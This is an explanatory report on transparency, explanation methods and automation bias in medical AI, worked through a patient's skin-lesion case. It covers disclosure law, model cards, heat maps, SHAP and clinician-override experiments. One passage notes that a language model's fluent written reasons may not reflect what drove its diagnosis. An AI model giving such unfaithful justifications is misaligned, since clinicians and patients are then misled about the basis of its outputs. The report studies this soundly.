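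The other gap concerns known failures, because a manufacturer can list only those it hears about. The government acknowledged that the MHRA was receiving few reports about medical software because people were not reporting incidents, not because incidents were rare. Reports rose appreciably when the government required some manufacturers to include a reporting link in their products, but it postponed a general requirement even though 51% of respondents had supported one. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor their devices, report serious incidents and send safety notices to affected customers. Those customers are hospitals and practices, so Helen would have to ask her GP surgery whether it had received a notice. A public search for device safety records is still only a proposal.

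The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires more disclosure. The instructions for use must specify the conditions a device is for, the patients it does and does not suit, and its intended users. They must also cover expected clinical benefits, performance characteristics and remaining risks. A manufacturer with a website must publish this information there and keep it up to date, so patients' families could in principle read it. Northern Ireland also follows the EU's device rules, so its disclosure requirements are closer to Ireland's than to Great Britain's.

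Article 13 of the AI Act adds disclosures specific to machine learning. Instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy, how the provider measured it, and foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger health. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for specific groups of people and relevant information about the training, validation and test data. They must describe changes the provider has planned, the arrangements for human oversight, and how users can collect and interpret the system's logs. This is close to the list Helen would want, although "where appropriate" gives the manufacturer some discretion to decide that a breakdown by age is unnecessary.

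Joan would have to wait for it, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including triage of emergency patients, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 13 also addresses the deployer, which would be Joan's GP practice, and does not require anybody to give her the instructions.

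### The American test of independent review

In the United States, a manufacturer's disclosures can help determine whether the FDA regulates its product. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to "independently review" the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

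Joan's tool would fail the first condition because it analyses a photograph, so the FDA would treat it as a device however much its manufacturer disclosed. The fourth condition matters for software that works from the health record, such as a program that recommends a treatment based on a patient's diagnosis and test results. Under this condition, the FDA expects the developer to explain in plain language what the software is for, which patients it covers, how its method works, what data it is based on and how well it did in studies. The clinician should also be able to see which facts about the patient the software used and which were missing. Software meant for emergencies will tend to fail this condition because clinicians don't have time to review that information.

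The FDA restated this test in revised guidance in January 2026 and kept the requirement of independent review. The agency had previously expected exempt software to offer more than one option. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

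The test is a sensible way to decide which products need less regulation, since a doctor who can check the reasoning can catch some of the mistakes. But a doctor with forty patients waiting may not check it, and the test doesn't account for that. The exemption also leaves patients with less information. The FDA doesn't review a product that passes the test, so it publishes no summary of the product's evidence, and the information that justified the exemption may be visible only inside the hospital's software.

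For products that the FDA does regulate, the agency published guiding principles on transparency with the MHRA and Health Canada in June 2024. They recommend telling users and patients about a device's intended use, development, performance, known biases and, where possible, its logic. People should also get information when they need it, such as a notice when the device is updated. The principles are sensible but not binding.

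### Model cards and the rule on source attributes

A model card is a short, standard summary of what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it works badly. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues popularised the format in their 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which emphasised reporting results separately for different groups of people. Something similar was briefly compulsory in American health care.

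The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software. When ONC finalised it, certified products supported care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. From 1 January 2025, developers of certified software that came with a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes" in nine categories, according to Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation*. These included quantitative measures of performance and a schedule for updating the tool and checking its fairness. The HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users had to have access to all this in plain language from within the record software, through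 a link if necessary.

ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged doctors to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, ONC proposed abolishing them. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) reported developers' view that most clinicians had neither the time nor the technical background to use the information while caring for patients. ONC added that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also had found no evidence of the benefits it had predicted, including savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models.

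The evidence that few clinicians looked at the attributes is weaker than it sounds. It comes from a letter that the developers' own trade association wrote in April 2025, when the duty was less than four months old. The companies that run record software could presumably count how often anyone opened the attributes, but the notice cites no such count. The claim is still quite believable. A doctor with a patient in front of her has little reason to read about training data, and she would need to combine the tool's sensitivity with her own clinic's prevalence before she could learn much from it.

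Model cards also matter to people other than doctors. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) argues that the main readers were always the hospital teams who buy software and oversee its safety, not clinicians on a night shift. Some commenters on the proposal agreed. The argument is a good one, because a purchasing team can turn down a tool whose developer tested it only on younger patients, which protects people who will never hear of a model card. A card would also help after a complaint, when a reviewer has hours to spend on one output and wants to compare what the developer promised with what happened.

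ONC received more than 6,400 comments on its wider proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association asked it to keep the decision-support requirements as they were. ONC removed 14 certification criteria rather than the 34 it had proposed, but it adopted its proposal on source attributes. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective from 28 December, removes the duties to support source attributes, give users access to them, and manage the risks of predictive tools, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

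Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends that they ask again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural clinic has much less bargaining power. Commenters had also warned that features removed from the rules might come back as paid extras, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC may address AI oversight again in its next rule, though it is unclear whether that would include new transparency requirements, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

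Many decision-support tools inside the health record also fall outside the FDA's device review. For those tools, the only remaining federal rule that Nonalgorithmic identifies is the ban on discrimination in patient care. Developers who want to stay exempt from FDA review still have a reason to explain their software, because the exemption requires that clinicians be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. But this doesn't give hospitals or patients a right to demand an explanation.

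### What manufacturers actually publish

Audits suggest that manufacturers publish little of this voluntarily. For *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr and colleagues searched company websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database for public information about 14 AI radiology products sold in the EU, all in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class. They scored each product on 55 questions. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Information about training data and limits on where to use the product was often missing.

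The 55 questions covered ethical matters such as consent as well as clinical performance, so a product that scored 29% might still publish much of what Helen needs. Hospitals may also receive documents that the public never sees, but Helen has only the public record until the practice agrees to show her more.

Disclosure is similarly limited in the United States. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 1,012 AI devices and scored each out of 17 for what it disclosed about the model and its testing. The average was 3.3. Over half the summaries reported no measure of performance, so a reader could not do the prevalence calculation. Average scores rose by 0.88 points after the FDA and its partners published principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, which suggests that voluntary principles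 improve disclosure only slightly.

### Cost and trade secrets

Developers have objected to disclosure mainly because of the burden. They told ONC that its requirements would hold back innovation, and that it was "simply unacceptable" to impose them on certified record software but not on similar AI sold by other technology companies. They also complained that the rule covered predictive tools that used any item in a national list of health data, which included items such as telephone numbers that these tools are unlikely to need.

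The complaint about unequal treatment is reasonable. A hospital could buy a sepsis model from its record supplier with a full set of source attributes, or from another company with none, and the better-documented product would have higher compliance costs. ONC admitted that it lacked the authority to treat similar technologies alike. But extending the duty to everyone would also have removed the inequality, and would have left patients better off. The estimated savings from the new rule don't settle the question either, because the US health department's figure of $1.55 billion covers the whole package, and ONC assumes that developers will invest what they save rather than lower their prices.

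Trade secrecy is a more serious concern for some facts than for others. A competitor could learn something from the exact sources of a training set or how a company labelled it, and a company that has paid for an unusual collection of images has a reasonable interest in protecting it. A competitor would gain little from knowing that a tool excludes bleeding patches, that the threshold is 0.10, or that the practice was running version 2.3 in August. Results by age and sex might embarrass a company, but that doesn't make them trade secrets. Where the training data are sensitive, a summary such as "60,000 photographs from hospital skin clinics, few of them of people over 70" would give Helen the information she needs without letting anyone rebuild the model.

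## What an explanation of a single output can and cannot show

Even if a manufacturer published everything on Helen's list, she still would not know why the software rated this patch "low risk". Developers have several methods for explaining a single output, and some tools show such an explanation next to the score. Most of these methods run a second calculation after the model has produced its output. The explanation can therefore misstate how the model reached that output, even when the diagnosis is correct. It can also be accurate when the diagnosis is wrong.

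### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's output. The simplest way to make one is to cover a small square of the image, run the model again, record how much the score changes, and repeat across the whole image. Faster methods work backwards through the network from the score to estimate which regions the score was most sensitive to.

If the brightest area on Joan's photograph were a hair or a ruler, Helen would have a strong objection. *Context-dependent Explainability and Contestability for Trustworthy Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Güzey, Uçar and colleagues, 2022) mentions a real case in which surgeons' ink marks on the skin raised a model's melanoma scores and caused false alarms. A map that highlights the patch itself is much less informative. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) points out that such a map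 shows where the important pixels are but not what mattered about them. The colour, the border and a reflection from the lens could all be in the same bright area.

### Contribution scores and counterfactuals

Some tools work from a form or a health record, and their explanations usually give each input a share of the result. Suppose Joan's practice used such a tool. It starts every patient at a 2% risk of skin cancer, then adds 3 percentage points for being 70 or over, 2 for a patch wider than 6 mm, 4 for growth and 4 for bleeding. If the patch has both grown and bled, the tool adds another 6. It recommends a referral once the risk reaches 10%.

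| What the form records about Joan | Risk | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 74, patch 8 mm wide, no growth or bleeding | 7% | No |
| The same, with growth | 11% | Yes |
| The same, with bleeding | 11% | Yes |
| The same, with growth and bleeding | 21% | Yes |

For the first row, an explanation would attribute 3 points to Joan's age and 2 to the width of the patch. This is accurate but doesn't help Helen, because it describes the form, and whoever filled it in never asked about growth or bleeding.

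The 14 points in the last row are harder to divide, because they come from growth and bleeding together. SHAP, a widely used method, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the results. Growth adds 4 points if it comes before bleeding and 10 if it comes after, so SHAP gives 7 points to each. Without the bleeding, Joan's risk would be 11%, not the 14% that a GP might infer from "bleeding: 7 points". The shares also depend on the comparison patient, so Joan's age contributes nothing if she is compared with another woman of 74.

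LIME, another common method, makes many small changes to a patient's inputs and fits a simple formula to the model's resulting scores. The formula only approximates the model for inputs close to that patient's, and the approximation can be poor.

A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have changed the result. A program finds one by searching for the smallest change that moves the score across the threshold. For the first row, it might report that Joan would have qualified for a referral if the form had recorded growth, which is the fact Helen needs to bring up. But there are usually many counterfactuals, and some are useless. For example, if the form had recorded growth alone, Joan could also learn that the tool would have cleared her at 69.

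With images, a second model redraws the picture until the result changes, and it may alter several features at once. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 118 people without medical expertise rated the redrawn pictures higher than two other kinds of explanation for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those ratings don't show that the pictures helped anyone notice a mistake.

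### Similar past cases and confidence figures

An image model turns each picture into a long list of numbers before it produces a score. A program can find the past pictures with the most similar lists and show them with their confirmed diagnoses. A dermatologist might see at once that the patches in those pictures look nothing like Joan's. However, pictures can also have similar lists because the same camera took them in the same light, and a few matches with harmless diagnoses are poor evidence about a patient's risk.

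Güzey and colleagues tried to make the comparison more medically meaningful. Their models were designed to detect sepsis and a serious bowel disease in premature babies from heart rate and blood oxygen. Normal heart rhythms vary with a baby's maturity and sex, so they compared each baby with others of the same sex and similar maturity. This let them identify cases that two models had misclassified. The study included only 48 babies, all from one Turkish hospital, so it's best read as a demonstration of the method.

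Confidence figures are meant to show how far to rely on a result. Sometimes the figure is just the model's score, and sometimes it measures how much several versions of the model disagree. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a paper on how people delegate questions to AI, cites earlier research showing that neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so that high-confidence predictions are often wrong. Even a well-calibrated figure would not show that Joan's score left out the bleeding.

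A diagnostic score can mean little until someone has tested it. DEXI, a recent AI tool, rates skin lesions from 0 to 10 and names features that contributed to the score, such as asymmetry and colour. In HealthDay's *AI Tool Helps Doctors Spot Skin Cancer* (2026), Mayo Clinic dermatologist Jenny Link said she used to look at a patient's score without knowing what to do with it. Her team then compared the scores with dermatologists' assessments of 261 lesions and identified 3.0 as a possible threshold for deciding between monitoring and a biopsy. The threshold still needs testing on other patients, and DEXI does not factor in a patient's age or history of melanoma.

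### Reasons written by a language model

A language model generates each piece of text to fit the image and the text so far. It can produce a fluent paragraph about an "even colour and regular border", but nothing in this process guarantees that either feature affected the diagnosis. Because the paragraph resembles a good justification, it is the easiest kind of explanation to read and perhaps the easiest to believe.

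*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested AI explanations with 85 doctors and medical students. Each examined 80 chest X-rays with help from an AI tool, which gave written reasons, a heat map, both or neither. Written reasons led participants to rely too much on the tool, but reasons combined with a heat map were the most useful explanation. The map may have given participants something to check the text against. Explanations were harmful when their quality did not match that of the advice, for example when a correct diagnosis came with mostly incorrect reasons.

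### Does the explanation match the model?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model did. One way to test a heat map is to blank out the areas it marks as important and check whether the model's score changes more than when random areas are blanked out. Another is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers. The map should then change a great deal, because the model no longer contains anything it learned.

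A doctor's view that a heat map looks sensible does not show that the map reflects how the model reached its output. Researchers at IIIT Hyderabad compared heat maps from four models with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays, according to the Russian news report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026). On typical cases, the maps located disease no better than a template showing where it usually appears. Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, produced maps that clearly depended on the particular image, but only on unusual cases. Radiologists' judgments of how plausible the maps were for 124 cases also differed from the automatic measure.

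This audit tested whether the maps highlighted the disease, which is slightly different from whether they faithfully showed what the model relied on. A map that highlights the wrong place may be faithful to a model that relies on the wrong place. Such a map should be the most valuable kind for someone challenging a result, provided that somebody recognises what it means.

### The 2023 experiment with biased models

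In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians recognise it. Between April 2022 and January 2023 they recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

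Each clinician judged two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%, and then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model, and the other three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making it predict a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

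| AI assistance | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction alone | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction alone | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heat maps may help against a biased model, but the result is too uncertain for anyone to rely on them to restore the lost points.

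The maps contained evidence of the model's bias. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, reports that they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. But to recognise the bias, a clinician had to infer from coloured bones on an X-ray that the model was responding to the patient's age. A sentence such as "this result depends mainly on age" might have worked better, though the experiment did not test one.

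### What later experiments found

Euronews (2024) reported on an experiment that compared two kinds of AI explanation for chest X-rays. As RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions* explains, one kind put a box around the suspicious area, and the other showed similar images from previous cases. When the AI was right, doctors were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. Doctors' accuracy depended far more on whether the AI was right than on the type of explanation.

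Two experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three forms of language-model advice. Those given a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons did best, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI. That gain includes the benefit of the diagnosis as well as the reasons, but radiologists given only a diagnosis or a list of possible diagnoses did worse. Those given the list were more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, according to LMU München's press release, *Medizinische Diagnosen*. This may be because a list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

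*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested 153 primary care doctors on skin conditions. The doctors performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026).

The difference probably arose because the radiologists could check each reason against a type of scan they read every day. Other studies of specialists give this some support. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone. However, more experienced dermatologists did not gain more than others, as they should have if expertise alone explained the benefit. The systematic review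 of imaging also includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, but adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant increase. Joan's GP is most like the primary care doctors, so there's no good evidence that an explanation would have improved the decision about her leg.

Xu and colleagues also tested 623 lay people, who judged whether moles were cancerous. Every kind of explanation made them more accurate, largely because they deferred to a tool that was usually right. Language-model explanations raised their confidence even when the tool was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. This is worrying for Helen, who could read a well-written account of why her mother's patch is "low risk" and decide against a challenge she is right to make.

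Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% considered it important that AI explain its diagnosis. Half of them trusted false diagnoses across the methods tested.

A diagnostic tool can withhold doubtful predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with a model similar to the one in the Michigan experiment. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more disease. That is a bad trade-off for a patient like Joan, who fears a missed cancer.

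### Explanation or tested performance?

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that checking whether a system works is a more reliable safeguard than explaining it. Part of its evidence is that the Michigan clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 points when they saw a biased model with explanations. But accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model without explanations, so the 9.1-point fall measures the harm from the bias and doesn't support the paper's claim that transparency itself can be counterproductive.

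*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* compares AI with human experts, as is common, and cites a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points better at finding lung lesions with heat maps than with unexplained AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, reports more mixed results. Explanations often raised clinicians' trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but they sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

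Testing can also miss errors. Güzey and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. In the hospital's records, these patients had died less often because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. The model's ratings would have looked accurate in a test on the same records, but anyone who saw that asthma lowered the risk score would have been suspicious.

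That kind of explanation describes the model as a whole, and it is most useful before a hospital starts using the tool. A hospital should choose a well-tested tool with no explanations over a poorly tested one with heat maps. But good test results can't settle Joan's case. For that, Helen still needs two items from Ploug and Holm's list: the key inputs and what would lead to a fresh decision. Both are simpler than a heat map.

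### The explanations patients ask for

Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current explanation methods mostly answer questions patients are not asking. Following the philosopher Passmore, they hold that a good explanation depends on what the person already knows and what puzzles them. A heavy smoker who asks why he has lung cancer may be satisfied with "probably because of the smoking", even though a deeper explanation in terms of mutations exists.

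A patient may be uncertain about a diagnosis, surprised by it, or suspicious that something has gone wrong. She might ask which alternatives the doctor considered, why the doctor followed the AI's advice, or why a neighbour with the same symptoms got a different diagnosis. A surprised patient needs a contrastive explanation, one that covers why the doctor ruled out the condition she expected. AI tools often don't provide this, and any explanation they do provide is simplified twice, first by the explanation method and then by the doctor.

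Ploug and Holm overstate their case when they claim that these explanations describe a model in general and don't explain a particular result. LIME and heat maps are both calculated for one case. Counterfactuals are designed to show why a model gave one result instead of another, and the step-by-step reasons in the radiology experiment included grounds for excluding other diagnoses, although the reasons a language model gives may not be its real ones. The rest of their argument is sound. No analysis of the photograph can explain why the GP followed the tool, and Helen's suspicion began with something she saw on her mother's leg. Ploug and Holm conclude that having an AI-generated explanation will only rarely affect a patient's basis for a challenge.

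### What the AI Airlock workshop concluded

The AI Airlock is a programme run by the UK regulator, the MHRA, to work through regulatory problems with real products. In March 2025 it brought together regulators, clinicians, companies and academics to discuss explanations. The resulting report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, is not formal policy. Participants agreed that different users need different explanations. Developers need to find and fix faults, and regulators need evidence about the whole model. Clinicians need to know why the tool produced a particular result and whether it fits accepted practice. Patients mostly want a readable account of how somebody reached a decision about their health.

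Participants feared that too much detail would overwhelm people and too little would encourage blind trust, so they favoured a short summary that users could expand. They also wanted a standard template for written statements of how a tool works. They doubted that numerical methods such as SHAP and LIME would help most clinicians, since these need explaining themselves. The most useful point for Joan's case is that a tool should make clear what information it lacked. A line on the GP's screen reading "no history of growth or bleeding supplied" would probably have helped her more than any heat map.

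Some of the other ideas are weaker. Participants suggested comparing explanations with what experienced clinicians find plausible, but the chest X-ray audit shows why a plausible map may reveal little about the image. The report also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but its summary describes an "ongoing tension" between performance and explainability.

### Giving contestability a score

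*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Contestability Assessment Score from 0 to 1. An assessor rates a system on eight properties, divides each rating by its maximum, multiplies the result by a weight and adds up the weighted ratings. Explainability has a weight of 0.30. Openness to contestation, traceability and safeguards for people who contest have 0.12 each, adaptivity and auditing 0.10 each, and ease of contestation and explanation quality 0.07 each.

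Their medical example is a hospital tool that reads chest X-rays and displays a heat map. Clinicians can escalate a disagreement, but patients have no formal appeal and nobody tells them they can contest a result. The tool still scores 0.551. The heat map alone adds 0.15, and the "minimal" safeguards add the full 0.12 because safeguards can only be rated 0 or 1. If the hospital also stopped clinicians from escalating disagreements, reducing both openness and ease of contestation to zero, the score would fall only to 0.477.

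The weights also give more credit to the wrong improvements. Replacing the tool with an inherently explainable model would add 0.15 to the score. A package of easier changes, including a formal appeals process and informing patients of their rights, would add only about 0.07. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, but more consistent ratings would not correct this imbalance.

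The mathematical definition of contestability is better than the score built from it. The definition includes the success rate of whichever group succeeds least often when it contests a decision. At this hospital, that group would be the patients, and their success rate would be zero.

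## How well clinicians catch a tool's mistakes

Joan's GP should have been her first protection against a wrong output. Researchers have run many experiments on whether clinicians overrule a tool when they should. Clinicians often follow advice they should have rejected, but some also reject good advice.

### What a check requires

To check an output, a clinician needs a view of the case that didn't come from the tool. Joan's GP could have formed one by asking about the patch and examining it before reading the result. That takes time, and skill that a GP who rarely sees a melanoma may not have. The GP also needs a reason to doubt this particular output, because nobody can investigate every result as though it were wrong.

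Automation bias makes clinicians less likely to catch a tool's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, traces the idea to aviation research. A GP who reads "low risk" before looking at the patch of skin is no longer judging it independently. She will probably also spend less time on it, since practices often buy such tools to save time. Her skill may fade if she relies on the tool for years.

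A clinician will also have few reasons to doubt the tool, because it is usually right. In the earlier example of 10,000 GP patients, about 1 in 1,600 of the people the tool cleared had cancer. If a GP saw two cleared patients a week, one of them would have a missed cancer about once every fifteen years, and the GP might never hear about it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify independently.

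### When checking reduces errors

Even a conscientious check can do harm, because the clinician may overrule the tool when it was right. Suppose a tool errs in a share *e* of cases. The clinician corrects a share *c* of its errors but spoils a share *w* of its correct outputs. The errors that remain are those she failed to correct plus those she introduced:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

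Suppose a tool is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, and a clinician who checks its outputs corrects a fraction *c* of its errors but wrongly overrides a fraction *w* of its correct outputs. If she accepted every output, her error rate would be *e*. Checking lowers that rate only if the share of cases she corrects, *ec*, is greater than the share she gets wrong by overriding the tool, (1 − *e*)*w*. This requires *w* to be less than *ec* ÷ (1 − *e*).

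For example, if a tool errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and the clinician corrects half of those errors, she removes 50. To make fewer errors overall than the tool alone, she must change fewer than 50 of the 900 correct outputs to wrong ones, so *w*, the share of correct outputs she makes wrong, has to stay below about 5.6%.

| The tool's error rate | Limit on *w* if she corrects 50% of errors | Limit on *w* if she corrects 20% of errors |
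|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.4% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The limit gets stricter as tools improve. A clinician who wrongly overrides 3% of correct outputs and catches half the errors is a useful check on a tool that errs in 10% of cases. If the manufacturer cuts the error rate to 2%, the same clinician makes the results worse than the tool's alone.

The formula also shows why a hospital can't judge its clinicians by counting overrides. If a yes-or-no tool errs in 10% of cases and clinicians override 5% of its outputs, the final error rate could be anywhere from 5%, if every override corrected an error, to 15%, if every override replaced a correct output with a wrong one. Sánchez suggests studying override rates alongside clinical audit, and warns that a rate near zero could reflect an accurate tool as easily as uncritical acceptance.

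Counting errors this way treats a missed cancer and a needless referral as equally bad, which almost nobody believes. In the GP example, the tool cleared 7,925 people, 5 of whom had cancer. Suppose GPs' own questions would catch half of those cancers, or 2.5 on average. Someone who considers a missed cancer 100 times as bad as a needless referral should then accept up to 250 needless referrals to catch them, which is about 3% of the healthy people the tool cleared. A GP who referred only people whose patches had grown and bled might stay well under that limit. Joan's GP could have done this by asking two questions, while still trusting the tool in general.

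### Wrong prompts in breast screening

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers gave them a suggested grade for each mammogram, which the radiologists wrongly believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

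Sánchez gives the results for three levels of experience. The last column below comes from putting them into the formula, with *e* at 30%.

| Readers | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

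Somebody who accepted every suggestion would have been wrong 30% of the time. On this calculation, only the very experienced readers did better, and only slightly. The less experienced readers followed most of the wrong suggestions and departed from about a fifth of the correct ones, though some of those departures may have been harmless, since neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice. But because the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers, it is a poor guide to how often this happens in a screening clinic.

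A tool can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a cancer. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten NHS breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) reports that the AI had missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. Where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

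So these readers did worse with the tool than without it. The Dratsch figures cannot show this because they compare readers' results after correct and incorrect suggestions. However, the sample was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test.

The same shift in attention helps when the tool is right. In an earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected more breast cancer with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which is an efficient way to search unless the cancer is outside those areas.

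The benefits of AI support can outweigh the losses overall. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Sánchez reports that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory test with ten readers, and a health service would be right to give it more weight when deciding whether to use AI. But even if AI support finds more cancers overall, when the tool misses a woman's cancer, her readers may be less likely to find it than if they had worked without the tool.

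Evidence from ordinary care is harder to find. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. They still caught a far larger share of errors than the radiologists in the mammography experiment. One likely reason is that most doctors have learned to read heart traces and can recheck one in a minute or so.

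### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of how doctors respond to a language model's wrong advice. The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

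Doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Reading the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

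The 76.1% covers all six cases, including three with good advice. If these doctors did as well on those three as the other group did overall, they were right in about 62% of the three cases with planted errors. So they often avoided the error, either by spotting it or by never asking ChatGPT. By that estimate, they still got more than a third of the flawed cases wrong, even though their training had covered this problem.

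Advice may be more dangerous when it comes early, because the doctor has had little chance to form an independent view. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a system that made suggestions while doctors were still taking the history and forming their first ideas. This study, too, found signs of over-reliance.

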